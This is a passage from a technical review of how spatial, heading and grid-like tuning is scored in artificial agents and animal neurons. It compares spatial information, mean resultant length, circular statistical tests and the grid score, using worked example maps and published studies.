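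*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) still uses spatial information as a main measure. Its agents were trained to find a reward in a small T-shaped maze, seeing only the squares close to them. In the layer representing hippocampal region CA1, units had more spatial information in agents with a recurrent memory than in agents without one. They also had lower sparsity, which means their activity was more selective for place. The evidence for the difference in spatial information was fairly weak in the standard maze (p = 0.02) and stronger in a longer one (p = 0.0006). The tests treated 200 units as independent observations, but units in the same network share their inputs and training, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence.

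The number of position bins also limits the score. Pedamonti and colleagues divided the best route from start to reward into seven positions when they analysed the agents' behaviour. If a unit were scored over seven equally visited positions, its score could not exceed about 2.8 bits, however selective the unit was.

#### Average activity is not the whole signal

Spatial information uses only a unit's average activity in each place. Souza, Pavão and colleagues (2018), in *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding*, tested whether this matters by simulating eight types of cell on a track with 25 positions, with 30 runs per cell. They trained a decoder, a model that guessed the animal's position from a cell's firing rate, and compared its accuracy with each cell's score.

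Spatial information matched decoding accuracy poorly. At about 10% correct decoding, where chance is 4%, spatial information was roughly 2 bits per spike for a place cell with little background firing, about 0.01 for one with heavy background firing, and about 1.3 for a cell tuned on only some of the runs. Making that last type of cell tuned on more runs, while keeping its average firing the same, improved decoding but hardly changed spatial information.

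Ordinary mutual information, calculated after sorting the firing rates from individual runs into four levels, tracked decoding accuracy much more closely. So did spatial information after Souza and colleagues expressed each value relative to scores from shuffled positions. Recordings from rats gave similar results. In one example session, information per spike explained less than 1% of the variation in decoding accuracy between cells, while mutual information explained 67%.

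This is a reason to report a shuffled baseline with every score for artificial units. The baseline would also help with the spatial representation score, which has no natural zero.

### Four artificial maps

Applying the formulas to invented maps, where the right answer is obvious, shows how the scores behave. The values below are new calculations with the printed formulas, not results from Liu and Borisyuk. They use a 30-by-30 grid with points 10 apart, count pairs in both orders, and include self-pairs. Values for smoothed maps are approximate.

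**Half and half.** Every point in the western half is +1 and every point in the eastern half is −1. All the products in the formula equal 1, so $S$ is the average total weight of the points that share a given point's sign. The weights around a point add up to 99 on average, with about 77 from the point's own half and 22 from the other half, so $S \approx 77$.

A unit with one narrow field is the textbook example of a place-like unit, but it can score low. In this example, the unit's activity is 1 on a 3-by-3 block of points (an area of 30 by 30) in the middle of the arena and 0 elsewhere. After subtracting the mean, its activity is 0.99 on the block and −0.01 elsewhere. The block contributes 60.0 to the numerator and the background contributes 8.7. The denominator is 8.91, so the score is only about 8.

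Smoothing raises the unit's score by enlarging its field. With the water-maze weights, the part of the map above average grows from a 30-by-30 block into a disc almost 150 across, and $S$ rises to about 35. Much of a small field's score therefore depends on the smoothing width rather than on the unit.

In a fine checkerboard, neighbouring points alternate between +1 and −1. Half of the weight around each point belongs to points of the same sign, however fine the pattern is, so $S \approx 50$. Checkerboards with squares 30 or 50 wide score almost the same.

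In **random noise**, each point has an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the mean is then subtracted. The average score is about 38. It is about 32 if the values are drawn from a normal distribution instead, and about 50 if each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Liu and Borisyuk normalise the score by dividing by $\sum_i \tilde a_i^2$, partly so that a map will not score highly just because its values are polarised. The division removes the overall scale, but when values are placed at random, a map with only two values still scores over 50% more than a map whose values follow a bell curve.

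Smoothing also raises the score of noise. With the water-maze weights, a unit that produces new random activity at every step in an evenly sampled arena gets an average $S$ of about 47, though individual maps vary by several points. Neighbouring points on the map share much of the same data, so the noise forms blobs. The cleanly tuned unit with the narrow field scored lower, at about 35, after the same smoothing.

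### Why fine patterns do not score zero

A checkerboard changes sign at every step, so a score that rewards separation between positive and negative areas might be expected to be near zero. It is not, because $S$ never subtracts anything when nearby points have opposite signs. Writing $w_{ij}$ for the distance weight, we can express the same score as

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\tilde a_i\tilde a_j \;+\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,|\tilde a_i|\,|\tilde a_j|}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

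The two terms are equal when two points have the same sign, so half their sum is the original product, and they cancel when the signs are opposite. The sum on the left depends on how the signs are arranged. After division by $\sum_i \tilde a_i^2$, it is about 55 for the half-and-half map, 1 for noise and 0.1 for the fine checkerboard. The sum on the right does not depend on the signs and is 99 for both the half-and-half map and the checkerboard, and half of that 99 is the checkerboard's score.

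A grid-like unit also scores poorly. A smooth triangular lattice with peaks 100 apart, made by adding three waves, scores about 37, which is close to unsmoothed noise and about 10 points below smoothed noise. Smoothing the lattice leaves its score near 37, because dividing by $\sum_i \tilde a_i^2$ cancels the lattice's loss of strength. A ranking of units by $S$ could easily place a perfectly regular grid-like unit below a unit with no spatial tuning.

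Using only the signed sum would keep fine patterns from getting inflated scores, but it would not identify the lattice. The lattice's signed sum is about 3, compared with 1 for unsmoothed noise and about 25 for smoothed noise. Detecting repetition requires comparing the map with a shifted or rotated copy of itself, as the grid score does.

The other consequence is that units active in large regions score higher. A unit that is active in one square block scores about 8 if the block is 30 wide, 18 if it is 50 wide and 45 if it is 100 wide. A unit active in exactly one quarter of the arena scores about 67. Real place cells often have fields much smaller than that. This also affects comparisons between agents, because the quadrant position task, which trains an agent to predict which quarter it is in, favours units whose active regions are the size that gets a high $S$. Liu and Borisyuk found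 that this task produced the highest spatial scores among their categorical tasks.

### The same maps under the other measures

Mean local variance works much better for the narrow field. Only 49 of the 676 windows overlap the 3-by-3 block, so the map scores about 0.26, and about 0.3 after smoothing. Unsmoothed noise scores 0.98 and smoothed noise about 0.5, so the measure correctly ranks the place field as more place-like than noise in both cases.

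Whether a periodic map scores well depends on its spacing. A checkerboard of four large squares, each 150 wide, scores well (0.25) because most windows lie inside one square. The fine checkerboard scores 1.00, slightly worse than noise. The triangular lattice scores about 0.6 when its peaks are 150 apart and 0.8 when they are 100 apart. Both scores are worse than that of smoothed noise, so a researcher who selects the smoothest maps would miss these grid-like units. The researcher would select the coarse checkerboard but could not tell from its score that it repeats.

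Spatial information depends on how much of the arena is active and how strongly, but not on how the active areas are arranged. If all bins are visited equally, shuffling a map's 900 points does not change its score. The half-and-half map and the fine checkerboard both score exactly 1 bit if their activity is 1 and 0. A single field covering 4% of the arena scores 4.6 bits, and so do four separate fields covering 1% each. A grid-like unit with small, sharp peaks therefore scores as informative, which in a sense it is, but the score cannot distinguish it from a unit with one larger field or with scattered fields.

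Bin size also affects the score. If we merge the points into 2-by-2 bins, every bin of the fine checkerboard contains two active and two silent points, so all the bins have the same average and the score falls from 1 bit to 0. The half-and-half map still scores 0.93 bits.

Smoothing lowers spatial information, the opposite of its effect on $S$. It spreads the narrow field over a wider area, so the field's score falls from 6.6 bits to about 2.2. The score for noise falls almost to zero, because averaging brings every point close to the unit's baseline and the formula does not rescale the remaining differences. The smoothed lattice also scores near zero, at about 0.02 bits. Spatial information is the only one of the three measures that places smoothed noise near the bottom of its range and the narrow field well above it.

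The table shows the results. The spatial information values assume that activity ranges from 0 to 1 before smoothing and that the agent visits every point equally often. A unit counts as more spatial when $S$ or spatial information is higher, or when mean local variance is lower.

| Map | Spatial representation score | Mean local variance | Spatial information (bits per unit of activity) |
|---|---|---|---|
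| Half active, half silent | 77 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| One narrow field, 30 by 30 | 8 | 0.26 | 6.6 |
| The same field, smoothed | about 35 | about 0.3 | about 2.2 |
| Coarse checkerboard, squares 150 wide | 67 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fine checkerboard, squares 10 wide | 50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Triangular lattice, peaks 100 apart | about 37 | about 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same lattice, smoothed | about 37 | about 0.8 | about 0.02 |
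| Random noise, evenly spread values | 38 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| The same noise, smoothed | about 47 | about 0.5 | below 0.01 |

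## Scoring how heading-like a unit is

Headings run in a circle, so ordinary averages fail on them. The ordinary average of 359° and 1° is 180°, the opposite direction. Researchers avoid this by treating each heading as an arrow and averaging the arrows. The length of the average arrow shows how strongly a unit prefers one direction. This works well for a unit with one preferred heading, but the length can be zero for a unit with several.

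### The mean resultant length

Suppose a heading map gives a unit's activity $a_k$ at evenly spaced headings $\theta_k$. Draw an arrow of length $a_k$ in each direction, lay the arrows end to end, and measure the distance from start to finish. Dividing by the total activity gives the mean resultant length:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\left(\sum_k a_k\cos\theta_k\right)^2+\left(\sum_k a_k\sin\theta_k\right)^2}}{\sum_k a_k}$$

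The score is 1 for a unit that is active at only one heading and 0 for a unit that is equally active at all headings. The formula assumes that activity is never negative.

A unit with one smooth peak can be modelled as $a = b + \cos\theta$, where the baseline $b$ is at least 1. With $K$ headings, the cosine sum is $K/2$, the sine sum is 0 and the total activity is $Kb$, so $R = 1/(2b)$. If the activity just reaches zero opposite the peak ($b=1$), $R$ is 0.5. Raising the baseline to 2 halves $R$ to 0.25, even though the activity varies by the same amount. Sharper peaks give a larger $R$. A unit tuned like the head-direction cells of Taube and colleagues, with a linear peak about 90 degrees wide and no background activity, has an $R$ of 0.95.

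### The water-maze version

Liu and Borisyuk subtract the mean from each heading map, so the values add up to zero and dividing by their total is impossible. They instead treat the above-average and below-average points separately. In each group, every point becomes an arrow whose length is the size of its value, and Liu and Borisyuk average the arrows. If $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the lengths of the two average arrows, the direction representation score is

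$$D = \frac{L_+ + L_-}{2}$$

They call this measure the mean resultant length, but their description does not include dividing by the total activity, so the score as described depends on the size of the activations. A unit with activity $A\cos\theta$ scores $A/2$, so doubling its activity doubles its score. Heavier smoothing lowers the score by flattening the map. The spatial representation score does not have this problem, because its denominator removes the scale. The code for the direction score may also normalise the arrows, in which case the description is incomplete.

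Sharp tuning also does little to raise $D$. If two units both range from 0 to 1, one with a broad cosine peak has a $D$ of 0.25 and an $R$ of 0.50, while one tuned like a head-direction cell has a $D$ of 0.23 and an $R$ of 0.95. The sharply tuned unit's below-average points cover most of the circle, so their arrows largely cancel. Dividing each arrow by its group's total activity would not fix this, because the broad unit would then score 0.79 and the sharp one 0.62.

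The printed map formula adds another error. It does not divide by occupancy, so even a unit with constant activity can get a positive $D$ if the agent faces some headings more often than others.

In the water-maze agents, every auxiliary task except the reward tasks raised the average direction score. The heading tasks (angle distance, left-right turn and faced wall) produced the highest scores. The correct answers to these tasks go through one cycle per full turn, so training on them encourages the single-peaked tuning that $D$ can measure. The scores changed little after about a million time steps.

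### Why evenly spaced peaks cancel

$R$ is zero for a unit whose activity is $b + \cos(n\theta)$, with $n$ equal to 2 or more, however strong and regular its tuning. The unit's heading map has $n$ identical peaks, so turning it by $360/n$ degrees leaves it unchanged. The same turn must also leave the sum of the unit's arrows unchanged, which is possible only if that sum has zero length.

Splitting the map by sign does not help. The above-average headings form $n$ identical, equally spaced regions, and so do the below-average ones. Both average arrows therefore have zero length, and $D$ is zero.

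One of Liu and Borisyuk's six example heading maps shows such a unit, from an agent without an auxiliary task after 500,000 steps of training. The unit appears to respond periodically to heading, but its arrows are short, and they remark that the lengths do not reflect how consistent the unit is. They conclude that neither of their scores was designed for activity that is periodic in space or direction.

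The square arena could itself produce this kind of tuning, because turning it by 90 degrees leaves the distances to the walls unchanged. If the recording covered the arena evenly, a unit that responded only to those distances would have a heading map that repeated four times per turn, and therefore a direction score of zero.

Peaks that are not evenly spaced cancel only in part. Two equal peaks separated by an angle $\Delta$ give an arrow $\cos(\Delta/2)$ times as long as one peak alone would. At 90 degrees, 71% of the length remains, and at 120 degrees, half remains. The arrow points midway between the peaks, where the unit may be inactive. Two opposite peaks also cancel only in part if their heights differ. If one is twice as high as the other, a third of the length remains.

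Splitting by sign can change the result when a unit mixes several periods. For activity $\cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$, the sum of all the arrows is zero, but $D$ is about 0.27, compared with 0.50 for $\cos\theta$. Here the above-average and below-average arrows point the same way, whereas for a unit with one smooth peak they point in opposite directions. Plotting both arrows, as Liu and Borisyuk do, is therefore more informative than reporting the score alone.

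### Animal cells with several preferred directions

Some brain cells have several preferred directions. In *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex*, Zhang, Grieves and Jeffery (2022) recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, which combines the brain's own sense of direction with information from landmarks. The rats foraged in enclosures made of connected compartments. A two-compartment enclosure looked the same after a half turn and a four-compartment enclosure after a quarter turn, though lemon and vanilla scents marked different compartments.

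In the two-compartment enclosure, 48 of 575 cells had two opposite preferred directions. In the four-compartment enclosure, 67 of 743 had four, 90 degrees apart. Zhang and colleagues also found classic head-direction cells with a single peak, 27 with two compartments and 75 with four. The fourfold pattern was absent in a circular arena. Of 28 four-peaked cells, 21 kept the pattern when the rats first explored in the dark, so it did not depend entirely on vision.

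Some of the four-peaked curves came from combining data from different places. Nine of the 67 cells had only one preferred direction within each compartment, and it turned by 90 degrees from one compartment to the next. Another 29 kept several peaks within a single compartment, and the rest had no clear preference there. Researchers who find a multi-peaked unit in an artificial agent could check whether the peaks come from combining data by making separate heading maps for different parts of the arena.

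Multi-peaked tuning also occurs in an ordinary open arena. In *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024) recorded in the postsubiculum of mice, where most excitatory cells are head-direction cells. The 427 fast-spiking cells, which inhibit their neighbours, had broader and more irregular tuning than the head-direction cells, often with two or three evenly spaced peaks. Their tuning kept its shape when the mice moved from a square to a triangular arena, and it rotated when the researchers moved a landmark. The researchers could also decode the animal's heading accurately from the fast-spiking cells as a group.

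They reproduced the pattern in a simple simulation. Each output unit summed many single-peaked inputs with random weights, and many of the outputs had two or three peaks. Units in artificial networks also sum weighted inputs, so a layer downstream of ordinary heading-like units can contain periodic units even if the periodicity has no function.

### Multiplying the angles

To measure two-peaked tuning, Zhang and colleagues doubled every heading before calculating the resultant length. Headings of 10 and 190 degrees become 20 and 380, which are the same direction, so two opposite peaks merge into one. Multiplying by four does the same for four evenly spaced peaks. For any multiplier $n$,

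$$R_n = \frac{\sqrt{\left(\sum_k a_k\cos n\theta_k\right)^2+\left(\sum_k a_k\sin n\theta_k\right)^2}}{\sum_k a_k}$$

$R_1$ is the ordinary mean resultant length. Multiplying the angles by $n$ measures one component of the tuning curve's Fourier series, which describes the curve as a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The amplitude of the $n$th wave, divided by the average activity, is $2R_n$.

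The multiplier has to match the pattern. Four evenly spaced peaks still cancel when the angles are doubled, and doubling also makes two peaks 90 degrees apart cancel, although they gave a long arrow before. A high $R_2$ also doesn't prove that there are two peaks. A single sharp peak like that of a head-direction cell has an $R_2$ of 0.81, because doubling the angles widens the peak but doesn't split it.

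Calculating several components resolves much of this ambiguity. For the single sharp peak, $R_1$ to $R_4$ are 0.95, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.41. For two such peaks on opposite sides, they are 0, 0.81, 0 and 0.41. Duszkiewicz and colleagues calculated the first ten components for each cell and classified the fast-spiking cells by the strongest one. Only the first three components were stronger than in a control with the recording reversed in time.

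Zhang and colleagues added a direct test for repetition. They rotated each tuning curve in steps of 6 degrees and correlated it with the original at each step. Their twofold score is the correlation after a half turn minus the average correlation after a quarter turn in either direction. The score is high for a curve with two opposite peaks and about zero for a curve with one sharp peak, since the rotated peak does not overlap the original after a half or quarter turn.

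The table gives values for seven invented units. Each has activity between 0 and 1 and was recorded equally often at every heading. The sharp peaks are 90 degrees wide at the base. Directional information is calculated by applying the spatial information formula to headings, and is given in bits per unit of activity.

| Heading tuning | $R$ | Water-maze score $D$ | $R_2$ (angles doubled) | Directional information |
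|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad peak | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 |
| One sharp peak | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 2.28 |
| Two broad peaks, opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Two sharp peaks, opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| The same, with one peak half as high | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| Two sharp peaks, 90 degrees apart | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Four broad peaks, evenly spaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

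Directional information is above zero for every unit in the table, but it cannot distinguish one broad peak from two or four.

### Tests for samples of angles

The scores above describe the shape of a tuning curve. Other statistical tests take a sample of separate angles, such as the directions in which released homing pigeons fly off, and assess whether the angles could have come from a uniform distribution. The most common is the Rayleigh test, which rejects uniformity if the mean resultant length is too large for the sample size.

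In *Circular data in biology*, Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2018) compared tests of uniformity by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples from each of many known distributions and counted how often each test rejected uniformity. For a single peak, they found no good reason to replace the Rayleigh test unless researchers had specified the expected direction in advance. For 25 angles drawn from two equal peaks 180 degrees apart, the Rayleigh test did poorly on the raw data but better than any other test once the angles were doubled. When the peaks were 90 degrees apart, the Rayleigh test did very well without doubling.

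Landler and colleagues list three requirements for multiplying the angles: the number of peaks must be correct, the peaks must be evenly spaced, and each peak must be symmetrical. Researchers also have to fix the number of peaks in advance, because trying several multipliers and reporting the best result produces too many false positives. Even with the right multiplier, power fell as the number of peaks rose.

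The Hermans–Rasson test does not require a choice of multiplier. In a follow-up, Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2019), in *The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test*, recommended it for routine use because it was almost as powerful as the Rayleigh test for one peak and much more powerful for two opposite peaks. The reason becomes clear if we rewrite its statistic in terms of resultant lengths. For a sample of $N$ angles, with each angle counted once,

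$$V = \frac{4N}{\pi}\left(R_1^2 + 0.97\,R_2^2 + 0.11\,R_3^2 + 0.19\,R_4^2 + \dots\right)$$

Patterns with one or two peaks have nearly equal weight, while those with three or four have much less. In the simulations, no test reliably detected three or four evenly spaced peaks, even with 60 angles. Only a test by Pycke had useful power, and only when there were three tightly concentrated peaks.

These tests cannot be applied directly to a unit's activity, because a network produces a value at every time step rather than a set of separate events, and neighbouring steps are not independent. The water-maze recordings contain up to 43,200 steps. If we treated them all as independent angles, a resultant length of 0.02 would give a p-value of about 0.00000003, even though such weak tuning is negligible. Zhang and colleagues used a more suitable control, the same kind of time-shifting that Skaggs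 and colleagues applied to spatial information, with shifts of at least 20 seconds.

Circular tests are appropriate when each unit contributes one angle. Muessig, Ribeiro Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields*, studied cells that fire when a wall is at a particular distance and compass direction from the rat. They multiplied each cell's preferred direction by four and applied the Rayleigh test. In a square arena, the preferred directions of 187 cells from adult rats clustered strongly in line with the walls, but in a circular arena they did not cluster. This result describes the population and does not imply that any individual cell had four peaks. The same test could show whether the preferred headings of an agent's units line up with the walls of its arena.

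### Heading units in a network that predicts its next view

Abrate, Muessig and colleagues (2026) combined two of these measures in *From Movement to Cognitive Maps*, a study of how heading and place tuning develop. They trained a recurrent network of 500 units, without reward, to predict the next image from a panoramic camera on a simulated rat. At each step, the network received the current image, the two components of the rat's velocity and its turning speed. Training went through four stages, called crawl, walk, run and adult, with movement patterns modelled on rats of increasing age. Each stage started from the weights the previous one produced.

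Abrate and colleagues count a unit as heading-like if its mean resultant length is above 0.3 or its directional information is above 0.2 bits. They count it as place-like if its spatial information is above 0.3 bits, and a unit can be both. An earlier conference abstract, *A Recurrent Neural Network Model of Cognitive Map Development* (Abrate, Wills and Barry, 2025), describes directional information as the divergence of the heading map from a uniform distribution. The two measures are identical if the agent spends equal time at every heading.

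Some periodic units can qualify because a unit needs to pass only one of the two measures, but the smoothing limits how many peaks they can have. Abrate and colleagues divide headings into 60 bins and smooth the maps with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 30 degrees. Two narrow, opposite peaks still carry about 0.55 bits after that smoothing, so the unit counts as heading-like even though its resultant length is zero. Three evenly spaced peaks carry at most 0.13 bits and four about 0.02, so those units fail both criteria, however precise their tuning.

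The printed formula for the resultant length appears to contain a misprint, since its angles span only half the circle. With that formula, a unit with no heading preference would score 0.64 and count as heading-like. Only a minority of the study's units counted as heading-like, so the code almost certainly uses the full circle.

*From movement to cognitive maps*, an account of the study by the London doctoral programme LIDo, reports that heading units appeared before place units. Young rats develop the corresponding cells in the same order. In the paper's more detailed account, units tuned only to heading emerged at the walk stage, and their tuning then stayed stable. Place tuning continued to increase, but the number of purely place-like units reached the level in adult rats only in a separate network that also received simulated grid-cell input.

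Most of the later growth in heading tuning came from units that also responded to place, so Abrate and colleagues looked for the same trend in existing recordings from the rat hippocampus. After correcting for uneven sampling of headings, they found that cells tuned to both place and heading became more common with age.

The order in which the two types appear depends partly on the criteria. A unit can qualify as heading-like in two ways but as place-like in only one, and the information threshold for heading is lower. The input may also favour heading. If the velocity components follow the arena's fixed axes, as the position coordinates do, they give the direction of travel, which is usually close to the direction the simulated rat faces. The network would then receive something close to the rat's heading at every step, but would have to compute its position from images and movement.

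## Periodic patterns and the grid score

The place and heading scores described so far cannot detect repeating patterns. Researchers looking for grid-like units instead use the grid score, which compares a map with shifted and rotated copies of itself. It works well on regular triangular lattices, but it also gives high scores to some maps with no lattice and misses badly distorted lattices. The number of units that pass can change tenfold depending on the cut-off.

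### What a repeating code offers

In a corridor of 60 squares, a code with one unit per square needs 60 units. A periodic code needs only 12, split into groups of three, four and five. Units in the first group are active every 3 squares, those in the second every 4, and those in the third every 5, with their positions staggered so that one unit in each group is active on any square. The combination of active units repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 squares, so every square has its own combination. Neuroscientists call each group a module. In two dimensions, the cells of a module share one lattice but are shifted relative to each other.

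Modules also make path integration (tracking position from self-motion) easy. One step forward moves every module to its next unit, and this rule is the same everywhere in the corridor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* contrasts modules with cells that each have several irregularly placed fields. Those cells can also give every position its own combination, but a network would have to learn separately which combination follows each one.

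A drawback of periodic units is that each one is active in several places. A unit from the five-square module is active on 12 of the 60 squares, so seeing it active gives about 2.3 of the 5.9 bits needed to identify the square. The other four units in the module add no information, because all five repeat at the same distance.

The review argues that grid cells are not simply the most efficient code for position. It reports a search for the best non-negative code under different requirements. When there were more neurons than positions to tell apart, cells with a single field were always best. When neurons were scarce, the best code depended on whether it had to support path integration and on how the objective rewarded keeping positions distinct. A nonlinear objective favours codes that identify a position by a combination of cells because, unlike a linear one, it stops rewarding extra separation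 between positions that are already easy to tell apart.

| Objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Single place fields | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Several irregular fields per cell | Several modules of grid cells |

On this account, grid cells are the most efficient code only among codes that support path integration. An agent that can see landmarks has less need to track its own movements, and an agent in a small arena has few positions to tell apart, so neither is an obvious candidate for developing a lattice. However, the optimisations did not include training on reward, so they do not establish what a reinforcement learning agent will develop.

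### Computing the score

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* gives the standard procedure in full. It begins with an autocorrelogram, which shows how well a place map matches itself after every possible shift. For a map $R$ and a shift $\tau$, the value is the ordinary correlation between the map and its shifted copy:

$$A(\tau)=\frac{n\sum R(x)R(x-\tau)-\sum R(x)\sum R(x-\tau)}{\sqrt{n\sum R(x)^2-\left(\sum R(x)\right)^2}\;\sqrt{n\sum R(x-\tau)^2-\left(\sum R(x-\tau)\right)^2}}$$

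The sums run over the $n$ map points where both copies have a valid value. If the map is a triangular lattice, shifting it by one lattice step realigns the peaks, so the autocorrelogram has a central peak surrounded by six others.

The next step is to keep only a ring of the autocorrelogram, excluding the central peak and the outer edge. The central peak is uninformative because every map matches itself perfectly at zero shift. Correlations near the outer edge are unreliable because large shifts leave little overlap between the map and its copy.

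The ring is then turned by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees and correlated with the original each time. Calling these correlations $\rho_{30}$, $\rho_{60}$ and so on, the grid score is

$$G=\min(\rho_{60},\rho_{120})-\max(\rho_{30},\rho_{90},\rho_{150})$$

Six evenly spaced peaks line up again after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and fall into the gaps after a turn of 30, 90 or 150 degrees. The score is the lowest correlation at the first two angles minus the highest at the other three, so it can range from −2 to 2. This makes the test strict, since one poor match at 60 or 120 degrees, or one good match at any of the other angles, is enough to lower the score.

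The arena has to be large enough for the ring. Suppose the ring extends to one and a half times the lattice spacing. The water-maze arena is 300 units wide. If the lattice peaks are 100 units apart, the map has to be shifted by up to 150 units, where between 42% and 50% of it still overlaps the original. If the peaks are 200 units apart, the outer edge of the ring is at 300 units, and a map shifted sideways that far no longer overlaps itself.

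### Lattices, squares and stripes

The table gives new calculations that apply the formula to invented, smooth patterns in a very large arena. The ring extends from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average distance between neighbouring peaks (or stripes).

| Pattern | Lower of $\rho_{60}$, $\rho_{120}$ | Highest of $\rho_{30}$, $\rho_{90}$, $\rho_{150}$ | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular lattice | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.34 |
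| The same, stretched by 20% | 0.64 | −0.25 | about 0.9 |
| The same, stretched by 40% | 0.09 | −0.11 | about 0.2 |
| Square lattice | −0.20 | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| Parallel stripes | 0.04 | 0.02 | about 0 |

The square lattice is as regular as the triangular one, but it has the lowest score in the table because it matches itself when rotated by 90 degrees. Researchers need a separate 90-degree score to find square lattices, which are common in artificial networks. According to the 2026 review, many of the lattices in Cueva and Wei's early network were square.

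Units with striped firing patterns have a grid score of about zero, the same as a unit with one round field, whose ring looks much the same after any rotation. A low grid score therefore doesn't show whether a unit is periodic, and relying on it could mean missing the units that matter most. According to the review, studies of standard recurrent networks trained on path integration have found that band-like units track position, and that the networks can do so without their grid-like units.

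Stretching the lattice lowers its grid score gradually at first. In these calculations, the lattice was stretched at right angles to one of its rows of peaks. Stretched by 20%, it still passes any cut-off in common use. Stretched by 40%, it passes a cut-off of 0.1 but fails one of 0.3.

Real distortions are less uniform. In the co-emergence model, some units had a triangular pattern of fields locally, but the pattern bent near the walls, so the map as a whole did not repeat cleanly. When the simulated animal moved from an open arena to a maze of parallel corridors, the lattices broke up and their autocorrelograms showed bands. The triangular pattern gradually came back as training continued in the open arena. In two rooms joined by a corridor, some lattices slowly changed orientation from one place to another. All of these units would get lower scores if a single score were computed for the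 whole map. Computing the score separately for different parts of the arena would detect some of them, provided each part is wide enough to hold several peaks.

### False positives and what to compare with

Three small fields at the corners of an equilateral triangle are enough for a high grid score. The six shifts that move one field onto another form a regular hexagon, so after the central peak is removed from the autocorrelogram, the remaining ring looks like that of a lattice. The score is above 1 even though nothing in the map repeats.

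In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found high scores for units with a triangular arrangement but no periodic pattern, and concluded that a count based on the grid score alone is an upper bound on the number of grid cells. The co-emergence model also requires a grid-like unit to have at least four fields and positive correlations at both 60 and 120 degrees. Without the requirement for positive correlations, a unit with correlations of −0.05 at those angles and −0.40 at the others would score 0.35 even though it doesn't match itself at any of them.

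Random maps can also have high grid scores. Blurring a map of random noise removes its finest detail and leaves blobs of similar size at roughly similar distances from each other. An arena has room for only a few blobs, and in some maps they happen to form a nearly triangular pattern.

To judge whether a score is higher than chance, researchers compare it with scores from control maps. The type of control determines what "chance" means:

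- Time shifts, like those Skaggs and colleagues used, test only for stable spatial tuning. A unit that beats this control may still have fields no more regular than randomly placed ones.
- Moving whole fields to random positions keeps the fields and destroys their arrangement, so it tests regularity more directly.
- Blurred noise shows how often smoothness alone produces a high score. The blur has to match the smoothness of the real maps, since noise that is too fine or too coarse gives a different range of scores.

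Scrambling individual map points is a poor control for this purpose, because the result lacks the smooth blobs that cause the problem.

Even with a good control, some units will pass by chance. If the cut-off is the 95th percentile of the control scores, a layer of 512 units with no real lattice will have about 26 units that score as grid-like, on average. A study that searches many layers, checkpoints or networks for its best example needs a much stricter cut-off.

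### Fifty-eight units or 542

The co-emergence model shows how much the count can depend on the cut-off. Its network has 2,048 units and learns to predict the next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked version of the current one and a self-motion signal. It is never given its position. With a grid-score cut-off of 0.3, 58 units (2.8%) counted as grid-like. At 0.1, 542 units (26%) showed grid-like periodic fields.

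Neither number is fully accurate. The extra units include those with bent lattices, which a strict cut-off excludes for a reason unrelated to whether they are periodic. But the classification uses fixed cut-offs rather than a control distribution, so it is unclear how many of the 542 would appear by chance. Scoring blurred noise with the same smoothness would help to estimate this.

The number of grid-like units also varied between training runs. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed had an average of 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2) at the 0.3 cut-off. The number of place-like units was almost constant, averaging 299.4 (standard deviation 4.9). The paper suggests that part of the difference arises because grid-cell criteria are sensitive. If many units score just below 0.3, a small change in their maps can move dozens of them across the cut-off.

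By default, each unit's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory, as in most biological neurons. Without this constraint, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When the network could learn a constant offset for each unit, no units passed the grid-score cut-off. These drops probably reflect a real change, because both are large and the patterns that remained without the constraint looked irregular or striped. However, 58 is well above the ten-seed average, and comparing several seeds and cut-offs would give more convincing evidence about causes than comparing single networks.

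The study used the lenient cut-off of 0.1 for its sweep of 1,000 training configurations, so its finding that periodic units are widespread does not mean that strict lattices are widespread too.

### DeepMind's grid-cell agent

DeepMind's *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to connect grid-like units with navigation learned from reward. The work began with supervised training, in which a recurrent network received a simulated rat's speed and turning and learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. A layer of 512 units sat between the recurrent layer and the outputs, and dropout silenced a random half of these units at each training step.

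In that layer, 129 units (25.2%) counted as grid-like when compared with maps whose fields had been shuffled. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells, which fire along the edges of an arena. A small number were place-like.

The researchers then built the network into a reinforcement learning agent. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the layer's activity, and on later attempts its policy received this stored pattern and the pattern for its current position. In principle, comparing the two gives the direction and distance to the goal. The agent scored 289, compared with 212 and 225 for agents that used place-cell activity instead.

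Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the average score to about 126, compared with about 153 when randomly chosen units were silenced. This is better evidence than a high grid score that the agent uses these units, but it doesn't show that their periodic pattern itself matters. Units with high grid scores may also be more active or more informative about position than the average unit. A better control would silence units that were equally informative but not periodic. The comparison with place-cell agents has a similar weakness, because a learned layer and a set of simulated place cells differ in more than the shape of their maps.

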